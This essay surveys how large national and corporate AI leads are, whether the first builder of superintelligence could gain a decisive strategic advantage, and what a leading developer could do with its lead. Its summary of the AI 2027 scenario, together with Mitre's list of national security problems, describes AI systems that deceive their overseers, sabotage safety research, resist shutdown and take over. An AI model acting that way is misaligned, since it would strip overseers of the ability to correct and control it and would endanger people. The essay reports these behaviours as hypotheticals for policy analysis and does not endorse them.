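# What a Leading AI Developer Could Do with Superintelligence: Effects on National Security and the Economy

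## Superintelligence and what it means to be ahead

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As far as the public knows, it does not yet exist, but several private companies are trying to build it. A company or country that built it well before its rivals might turn the head start into wealth, access to other states' secrets, or military force. A company's own government might take over its project, and rival states might copy the project, sabotage it, or go to war over it.

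### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends only on effects, so software that ran most factories, freight and laboratories with a handful of staff would qualify even if it could not hold a conversation.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. A single AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts, write its software and learn an unfamiliar desk job about as fast as a good recruit. RAND, a US policy research organisation, uses the term more loosely. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, counts both human-level and superhuman systems as AGI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "potentially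 unknowable", so people are unlikely to agree on the date AGI arrived.

A chess program beats every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outperform the best codebreaker, weapons designer and trader by a similar margin, all at once. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect performance to keep rising predictably with larger models, more data and more computing power. Segal thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if they are right, but other researchers are more sceptical.

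An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. For example, small programs called kernels determine how efficiently a graphics processor (GPU) runs an experiment. A model that writes better kernels shortens each experiment, so the next model arrives sooner and may write even better kernels. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, led at writing kernels in July 2026. Faster kernels alone are not enough for an intelligence explosion, since a shortage of chips, electricity or good ideas could stall progress. But if AI systems do keep speeding up their own improvement, a lead of a few months could grow. Segal expects that the countries behind the United States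 and China would then never catch up.

### How to measure a lead

An AI lead is the time a rival would need to match the leader's present capability. scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Most published figures measure the backward-looking gap, which anyone can estimate from old test results. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires a forecast.

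The difference is large in practice. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 put its backward gap at about five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview. If scaling01's trend lines hold, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, with an error range of about nine to fourteen months.

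Turning test scores into months takes some statistics. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI fits these values to the record of successes and failures. It then plots each country's best models against their release dates and draws a trend line for each country. The horizontal distance between the lines is the gap in months.

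In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, scored 800 points against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so where DeepSeek's model has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten. CAISI estimated the gap at about eight months, while the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of two months. The two models tied at 96% on one set of mathematics contest problems, but on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. CAISI's estimate warrants some caution because CAISI works for one of the two competing governments. It is still the more credible estimate, because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results and included tasks that developers could not have practised on.

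A lead in points may also not match the lead in months, even on a single index. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 14 points a year after the September 2024 release of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by 8 points. At 14 points a year, that gap should equal roughly seven months, but the measured lag was only four. A sudden jump in the leading model's score would produce this mismatch, because it widens the gap in points without changing the date when the leader passed the follower's level.

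Percentages are a worse measure of a lead than months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. Only weeks later, CAISI found a gap of eight months. Both findings can be true, since a percentage difference in scores does not show how long the follower will take to close it.

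The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 beat every other model at designing web pages, but it was much weaker at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that let the intruder run any program, and Kimi K3 turned none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures describe what the developers could do with their own models, which is the relevant comparison for national security.

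Countries can also be ranked by computing power. Segal puts the US share of global GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75%, and China's at 15%. This five-to-one advantage in hardware has not produced a similar advantage in capability, partly because Chinese developers get more out of each chip, as *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes. But even when two countries have similar models, hardware limits how many copies each can run, and how fast. A country with an equal model and a fifth of the chips would have a much smaller digital workforce.

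The ranking of countries changes again when the measure is deployment. The Next Web (2026) reported that the United States ranks 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. Mitre argues from the history of military innovation that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If so, a country could lead on every test of AI capability and still fall behind in military power. However, the share of citizens who use a chatbot is weak evidence of what an army has adopted.

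### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Public comparisons rely on models that outsiders can test, but a developer can finish a model and start using it long before outsiders can test it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 counts from April because the February version may not have been the same model. Counting from February would lengthen the estimated lead over China from eleven months to more than twelve. scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July because the law on releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related abilities was unsettled.

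That suspicion is hard for outsiders, including governments, to check. Segal notes that knowledge of what the models can do is mainly inside the companies, so a breakthrough could catch a state unprepared. The hidden model is also the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion, since a company's own researchers can use it to build the next model.

Insiders also misjudge leads. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came closer to the best American models than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected any Chinese model to come for at least another six months. Its release also surprised investors, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

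### The frontier at the end of 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among them. China has dozens of developers behind them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and many publish their models' weights. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed.

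The leading company may have a much smaller lead over its nearest American rival than the United States has over China. scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on almost the same path on one popular index in July. The leading developer may therefore change from one release to the next.

Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The gap narrowed during the first half of 2026. In cyber tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. After Kimi K3 was released, the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the general gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In October, *China narrowing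 AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a record-low gap of about 3%, though this figure has the same weaknesses as other percentage measures.

By late November it was unclear whether Chinese developers would keep catching up. Much of their progress had relied on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned on 17 November that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. But OpenAI and Anthropic had been making distillation harder, and a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres came into force on 19 November. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai's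 next flagship model was already late, and Moonshot expected to go from six months between major releases to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

Together, the estimates in months suggest an American lead of about four to nine months in general capability, judged by models that outsiders can test. They don't show how much of that lead would survive if the United States changed its behaviour, such as by pausing development. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) splits Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. An American pause would slow China as well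 if the homegrown part is small, but China would use the pause to catch up if that part is large.

### From a lead to power

A lead of some months changes world politics only if several further things happen:

1. The lead lasts long enough for its holder to use it.
2. The developer, or its government, converts it into economic, cyber or military power.
3. Other actors react: rivals copy, arm, sabotage or bargain, and the home government regulates the developer or takes control of it.
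4. The result is dominance by one actor, a new balance among several, or war.

Any of these steps can fail. Mitre asks what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. To use that model to gain power over another state, its owner would need enough chips to run the copies, targets whose defences stayed weak, and a rival that did not retaliate. The most extreme claim is that these steps could end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

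Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd set out the dangers for RAND in February 2025 as five "hard national security problems", which Mitre then took to the Senate:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that destroys an enemy's ability to answer in kind.
- **Systemic shifts in power.** As armed forces adopt AGI widely, it might change what wins wars, for example whether hiding beats finding, and so favour the states that adapt best.
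- **Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction.** AGI might coach people without specialist training through the steps of making such weapons, or destructive malware.
- **Artificial entities with agency.** An AGI might act in the world on its own, against its makers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself bring on a war, because states may act on what they believe a rival can do or is about to do.

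The value of a short lead depends heavily on which of these problems turns out to be real. Being first by even a few months would matter for a wonder weapon, but a systemic shift would favor whoever adopts the technology best over years. Mitre also stressed that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, NSI's summary of a talk. For example, if a company keeps its best model secret, would-be bomb-makers can't use it, but rival governments have to guess how far ahead the company is.

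## Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (as given in Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). This is a very high standard. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other's cities, but neither can dominate the world, because the other would retaliate in kind. The standard also changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today (EA Forum, *Decisive strategic advantage*).

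An actor with this advantage could create a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Life under a singleton need not be uniform, because the agency might enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone.

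In Bostrom's view, a singleton could be good or bad. It could end arms races, which separate states find hard to stop because each fears falling behind. But unlike a badly run state today, a bad singleton would have no neighbours that could overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, so with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely. He thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. This could happen without anyone having a decisive strategic advantage, for example if states agreed to a world government.

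### Ability and willingness

An actor could also have the advantage and never use it. Bostrom therefore asks separately whether an AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether the project will use it to form a singleton. Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and governments may be just as cautious about bidding for world power. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom believes many factors that restrain humans would not restrain an artificial system.

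In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Pimpale defines an actor as having the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has, while it continues to develop its own. Pimpale reasons that such an actor would eventually dominate the world, even if it governed nobody else at the start.

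Under this definition, the same weapon can give a decisive advantage to one actor but not to another. Pimpale's example is a germ that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might release it, but a democracy would not, so it gives the democracy no decisive advantage. The definition also covers peaceful cases. If countries signed a treaty to build advanced AI jointly, with harsh penalties for anyone who broke away, the project's leaders would share a decisive advantage.

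Pimpale's definition is easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a state is able to halt a rival's research. But it also includes political will. Bostrom's definition treats capability and will separately, which works better for judging how threatened other states will feel. An election or a coup can change a government's intentions within days, so a rival that has to plan for the next ten years will look mainly at what the other side could do.

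### The argument in five premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the actor also goes on to dominate the world, the full argument has five premises:

1. One actor gets well ahead of all others in AI.
2. Its lead grows, or at least lasts.
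3. It converts its AI capability into economic and military power.
4. Its rivals can neither retaliate nor catch up.
5. It uses the advantage.

The doctrine also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can control it. Those who reject this assumption expect the AI itself to end up in charge. Amadori and colleagues treat this view as a separate "extinction doctrine".

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so modest doubts about each one compound. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

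### Getting ahead

Whether one actor can get far ahead depends largely on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from human level to far beyond it. Pimpale notes that when the idea of a decisive strategic advantage took shape in the early 2010s, some theorists expected programmers to write AI by hand, as they wrote chess engines. Such a program might rewrite itself and become superintelligent within hours or weeks, before anyone else had started. Today's language models need long training runs, so Pimpale expects a takeoff of months to years. Several projects could then be taking off at once, with none far ahead of the others.

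In a guest section of Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold gain would bring its output to the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world total.

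One reply is Bostrom's argument that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts slightly behind could still be far weaker when the leader reaches superintelligence. Another is that Christiano's calculation applies to small teams. A project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same $10 trillion, and Christiano has accepted that a major world power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily. So the first premise is fairly plausible for a state or a state-backed company, but much less plausible for a company on its own, given how closely OpenAI and Anthropic have tracked each other.

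### Keeping the lead

The obvious threat to a developer's lead is that its technology will spread to rivals. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that distillation lets America's adversaries copy the models behind the Pentagon's systems without breaking into them. A developer could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling that model. Grace doubts that hoarding a technology is always advantageous, even for someone who wants power. For example, a lone inventor of writing would probably have done better to share it.

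In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. The argument assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo suggested that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of about 30 years has plausibly been enough to conquer the world. At that faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a single company can guard its ideas for a few years more easily than a whole economy can for decades.

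Kokotajlo later found a mistake, which the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains with a simple model. Each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it has. Suppose that all projects keep their ideas secret and the follower starts τ years after the leader. Then

leader's ideas = I₀eᵏᵗ and follower's ideas = I₀eᵏ⁽ᵗ⁻τ⁾,

where I₀ is the number of ideas each project starts with and k is the rate of growth. The gap in ideas keeps widening, but the follower always reaches the leader's present level exactly τ years later. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

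If most new ideas are public, the leader's lead in time shrinks when everyone works faster. For example, a leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead if the rest of the world finds 100 ideas a year. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the rest of the world will find those 300 ideas in less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong and concluded that keeping the three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the 20th century.

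The correction assumes that everybody speeds up together. An intelligence explosion inside one company would violate that assumption, so a lasting lead remains possible. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

### Turning capability into power

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. It would bring hacking that cripples much of an enemy's force, swarms of autonomous drones, and weapons that nobody can yet imagine. Robots would take over physical labour, and the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If these economic gains grew into what RAND calls a decisive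 economic advantage, they might make conquest unnecessary.

Sceptics answer that intelligence is only one of the inputs. Pimpale lists others, including large amounts of power and slow, costly physical experiments. A new weapon also has to work alongside an army's existing equipment, and it may fail when first used in the field. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that enemies concentrate their fire on whatever is hurting them most. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jammers and netting. An army that relied on AI-driven machines would have to replace them constantly, so its strength would depend on how fast its factories could build them.

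Aschenbrenner's robots would speed up the factories too, though people would have to build the first generation of them at ordinary speed. But even on Aschenbrenner's forecast, a short lead may not be enough. At a century of progress per decade, the American lead of about four to nine months would be worth roughly three to eight years of ordinary military progress, far less than the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument. The 30-year figure is a guess that Kokotajlo admits to not having investigated in detail. For the third premise to hold with a lead this short, progress would have to be considerably faster than Aschenbrenner predicts, or a single breakthrough would have to matter more than the general level of technology.

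### Holding off rivals

Weisiger doubts that a superintelligence could guarantee victory, even if it planned better than any general. Commanders learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will lose only a third of the rounds on average, however clever the opponent is. Weisiger also notes that Germany's invasion of France in 1940 could have ended with German forces encircled if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. Even the best plan a superintelligence might have found for Germany would have been a gamble. This objection is weaker when one side has much better weapons, because unpredictability does not help a side whose every option is bad.

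Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to achieve. A state whose arsenal survives an attack can retaliate no matter how good the attacker's AI is, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* warns that a large AI gap could put such arsenals at risk. Rivals might also attack the leader's data centres before its lead became decisive.

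How a leader can use a capability depends largely on whether the leader can reveal it. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when the enemy knows about them, from covert ones, which don't. A state can threaten to use a public capability and may never have to follow through. Threatening to use a covert one, such as a way into an enemy's command network, would give the enemy a chance to fix the vulnerability, so the state has to strike without having tested the weapon on its real target.

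Defenders of the argument can reply that the leader does not need to defeat its rivals' armies. Bostrom suggests that it could use its technology to keep others from catching up in the areas that matter for its security, and Pimpale's definition requires little more than that. But China or the United States would probably treat the forced shutdown of its AI programme as an act of war, so the leader would still need a way to counter nuclear retaliation.

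### Using the advantage

Even a leader that could win might gain little from victory. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the government it wanted. Better propaganda might not help, because people might resist more if they suspected that an AI had written it.

It is also possible that no single actor would gain a decisive advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than humanity while different people and companies controlled them. Power would then be spread among many actors, as it has been with most technologies.

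However, fear could push a cautious government to act. Pimpale argues that a leader nearly certain of success would have a strong incentive to take its first real chance, because a competitor might catch up while it waited.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had already shown in Japan what they could do. The American and Soviet governments both knew that the monopoly was temporary, because Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb with the help of stolen American secrets. According to Pimpale, several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war in the late 1940s and early 1950s, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected to how many people would die: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies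 off the streets."

The United States also tried to prevent an arms race by agreement. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put all nuclear technology under an international body. It failed because Stalin saw that America and its allies could outvote the Soviet Union there.

Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether a preventive war against the Soviet Union would have worked in the 1940s. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This reader added that the Soviet Union had good air defences and might have overrun the rest of Europe after losing a few cities. The second reader has the better case, at least for the first years, when America had few bombs and only aircraft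 to deliver them.

The American nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition, and it certainly wasn't by Pimpale's, because the political will was missing. It is good evidence that being the only owner of a terrible weapon isn't enough to dominate other countries, but weaker evidence that leaders will show restraint, because the Americans might well have lost the war they chose not to fight.

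### The Spanish conquests

The Spanish conquests in the Americas, however, seem to be examples of a decisive strategic advantage. In the 16th century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, each with a few hundred men, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, which had millions of inhabitants. One reader of Grace's guide described the conquests this way and argued that two successes could hardly be a fluke.

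Others explained the Spanish conquests differently. The Spaniards carried diseases to which they were immune and the local people were not, and they took rulers hostage. They also had far more than a few hundred fighters, because local rebels joined them, wrongly believing they would be better off afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could win allies too. It might advise one side in a world war between human factions and be in charge when the war ended.

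That reply is fair, but if allies did most of the fighting, the conquests are evidence of what a small group can do against a divided opponent, and technology explains only part of the result. The epidemics were also luck, which no AI developer could count on.

Spain's technological lead over the Aztecs and Incas was also much larger than the United States' lead over China. They had never seen guns, steel swords or horses, and had no time to copy them. Spain won no such victories against European rivals with the same weapons. China is months behind the United States, and its engineers can study many American models as soon as they come out.

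### Stokes's five mechanisms

An actor could gain a great deal of power from AI without ever coming near world domination. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, assumes that AGI exists or is about to and asks how it could shift power between the United States and China. Stokes identifies five mechanisms:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
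2. Control over the world's information environment.
3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their makers' intentions.
5. Political effects that follow from the rest.

The five-premise argument relies mainly on growth and weapons. Stokes also lists ways the leader could lose. The first country to build AGI might be the first to lose control of it. AGI could also harm the country's politics, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion its effects on society and keep the country united.

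Stokes argues that AGI would bring a state dominance only if the state used it to produce wealth, power and influence. For that, the AGI must be able to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. An AGI that could run a port but cost more than the existing dockers and software would add nothing to national power. Stokes expects that turning AGI into wealth, power and influence will sometimes prove unworkable.

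*National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports both this and Mitre's point about adoption. It compares the spread of a technology to an environmental change in evolution, which suits some countries better than others. Railways, for example, favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. This matters for China, where Stokes finds that AGI is rising among the government's priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. If China reached AGI second but used ordinary AI across its industry, it might lose less than the dominance doctrine predicts.

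Stokes describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The dominance doctrine is about the third phase, but Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Stokes also advises the US government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If both governments plan this way, whoever builds AGI first will have to guard it against theft from the first day.

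## What a leading developer could do with its lead

A leading developer could keep its best system for its own AI research, sell access widely, give access only to chosen defenders or agencies, hand control to a government, use the system to stop rival projects, or use its lead time for safety work. It could also combine these options, and in 2026 Anthropic pursued four of them to some degree.

### Keeping the system or selling it

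A developer that reserves its best model for its own AI research can build the next one sooner, and rivals can't distil the model because they can't query it. But chips used for internal research bring in no revenue from customers, so the developer needs investors or sales of an older model to pay for them. It also needs good security, because others have reason to steal the model. Rivals who suspect that it has a hidden model may rush their own work.

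Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, including one known only as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than the company's Mythos 5. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for spending heavily on computing power to speed up its own research and for letting its Claude models lead 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated the company's calls for a slowdown (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #193*).

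Outsiders can't tell how large the effect is. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is reasonable for a company in a race.

Every leading developer sells access to its models. Sales pay for the next model and bring in customers who may be slow to switch. But rivals can train their own models on the outputs, and criminals and terrorists can try to misuse the model, so the developer needs safeguards that still work when millions of people use it. Safeguards also reduce revenue because they block some legitimate customers. Amodei says Anthropic's strong safeguards against biological misuse are among the choices that have hurt the company commercially.

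### Giving access to a chosen few

A developer can also restrict a dangerous model to people it trusts. Anthropic discovered in March 2026 that Mythos could hack at the level of a state, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Such a programme is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a model as good.

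Defenders have until the lead ends to make those repairs. On scaling01's forecast, they will have about eleven months before Chinese models match Mythos Preview. A hospital or water company that takes two years to update its software would gain little from the lead.

The developer also has to choose whom to trust, which is a political decision for a private company. Foreign governments it leaves out have a stronger reason to build or steal a similar model. Its home government may expect priority. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before telling the public.

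### Handing control to a government

No leading developer has handed its best system to a government. One that did would get public money, state help guarding against spies, and legal protection for working with its competitors. The government would have to be competent enough to run the project and restrained enough not to abuse it. Rival states would probably treat the project as a weapons programme, and some of the developer's staff might leave.

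Developers have so far offered governments much less than control. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The company would still run the system under this plan. A government could also use the law to take control without the developer's consent.

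### Stopping rival projects

A pivotal act is a single action that permanently changes the situation for the better, usually by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The standard example, from his *AGI Ruin* (2022), is using an AI system to destroy all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky used it to illustrate the scale of action required and did not recommend it.

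The act is appealing because one careful developer could protect everyone from the careless ones without having to govern the world. But it requires a system powerful enough to overcome every rival's defences that still does only what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks that any system weak enough to be safe by default would be too weak for the job. The developer would therefore have to solve the problem of control first, when it had the least time.

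Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that even planning a pivotal act does harm. He argued that other companies and governments will not trust a developer they suspect of preparing to disable their computers, and will race harder to avoid being at its mercy. Critch preferred that developers persuade governments to act through legitimate means. His objection is strong because a developer cannot easily keep such a plan secret from its own staff. No developer is known to have tried a pivotal act.

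### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which the American government takes over from the leading developers. By about 2027, AI systems can do the work of an AI researcher. The leading developer runs millions of copies, which make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Officials realise what is happening, and in 2027 or 2028 the government sets up a national project comparable to the Manhattan Project. It moves a few hundred of the best researchers to a secure site and builds enormous data centres.

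The project reaches superintelligence before the end of the decade. It spends part of its lead over China on making the system safe and then uses the system to build weapons and defences. From this position of strength, the United States offers other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they agree not to build superintelligence themselves.

In the story, the president and a small group of officials decide how to use the system, which depends on their having time to decide. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave time for caution, but a lead of one or two months would not. The current American lead of about four to nine months is between the two.

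### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that mostly keeps its best systems for its own research. Events unfold as follows:

1. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems make its algorithms improve 50% faster than human researchers could manage alone.
2. In early 2027 OpenBrain withholds a stronger system, Agent-2, from the public. Chinese spies steal it.
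3. Over the following months, hundreds of thousands of copies of its successors take over almost all of the company's research.
4. In September 2027 researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is undermining their work on AI safety.
5. In October someone leaks the findings to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

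The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee fears that China will overtake OpenBrain, so it lets Agent-4 continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals. Agent-5 is so useful and persuasive that officials give it more and more authority. It makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, builds a robot economy, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

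In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been deceiving them, and shuts it down. The researchers then build safer systems, whose reasoning people can read. The president gives OpenBrain the use of other American companies' computing power so that the United States keeps its lead during the pause. The new systems become superintelligent in 2028 and negotiate a settlement with China.

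The two endings diverge because of one vote by a handful of people. In the race ending, the committee formally stays in charge for a time, but Agent-5 makes the important decisions. In the slowdown ending, humanity survives, but the committee ends up with more power than any earlier government, which its members happen to use fairly well.

### Other possible futures

*AI 2027* assumes that progress is fast and that one company is clearly ahead. Two sets of scenarios relax those assumptions. One set, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes five futures. Progress levels off in one, and a few companies accumulate great power in another. The other three are an arms race between governments, cooperation between governments, and a runaway take-off.

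RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures and treats how centralised AGI development is as a main influence on who gains. If development is highly centralised, one or two governments, or the companies they work with, decide how to use the technology. If many groups can build AGI, no group can decide for the others, and a cautious leader can't make them wait.

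These sets of scenarios give no strong reason to think any one future is likely, but they show how much Aschenbrenner's story and *AI 2027* depend on there being a single leader. If three companies have nearly equal systems, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now, a vote inside one of them has much less effect on the outcome.

### How the predictions have fared

*AI 2027* has so far predicted the technology better than the behaviour of companies and states. It put the best Chinese developer about six months behind in 2026, which fits most estimates. Its forecast that AI would noticeably speed up AI research also looks right, though perhaps a few months early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026.

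But in the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and no actual company has had such a clear lead. China also merges its AI research into one state-led project in mid-2026 in the scenario, whereas dozens of actual Chinese developers still compete.

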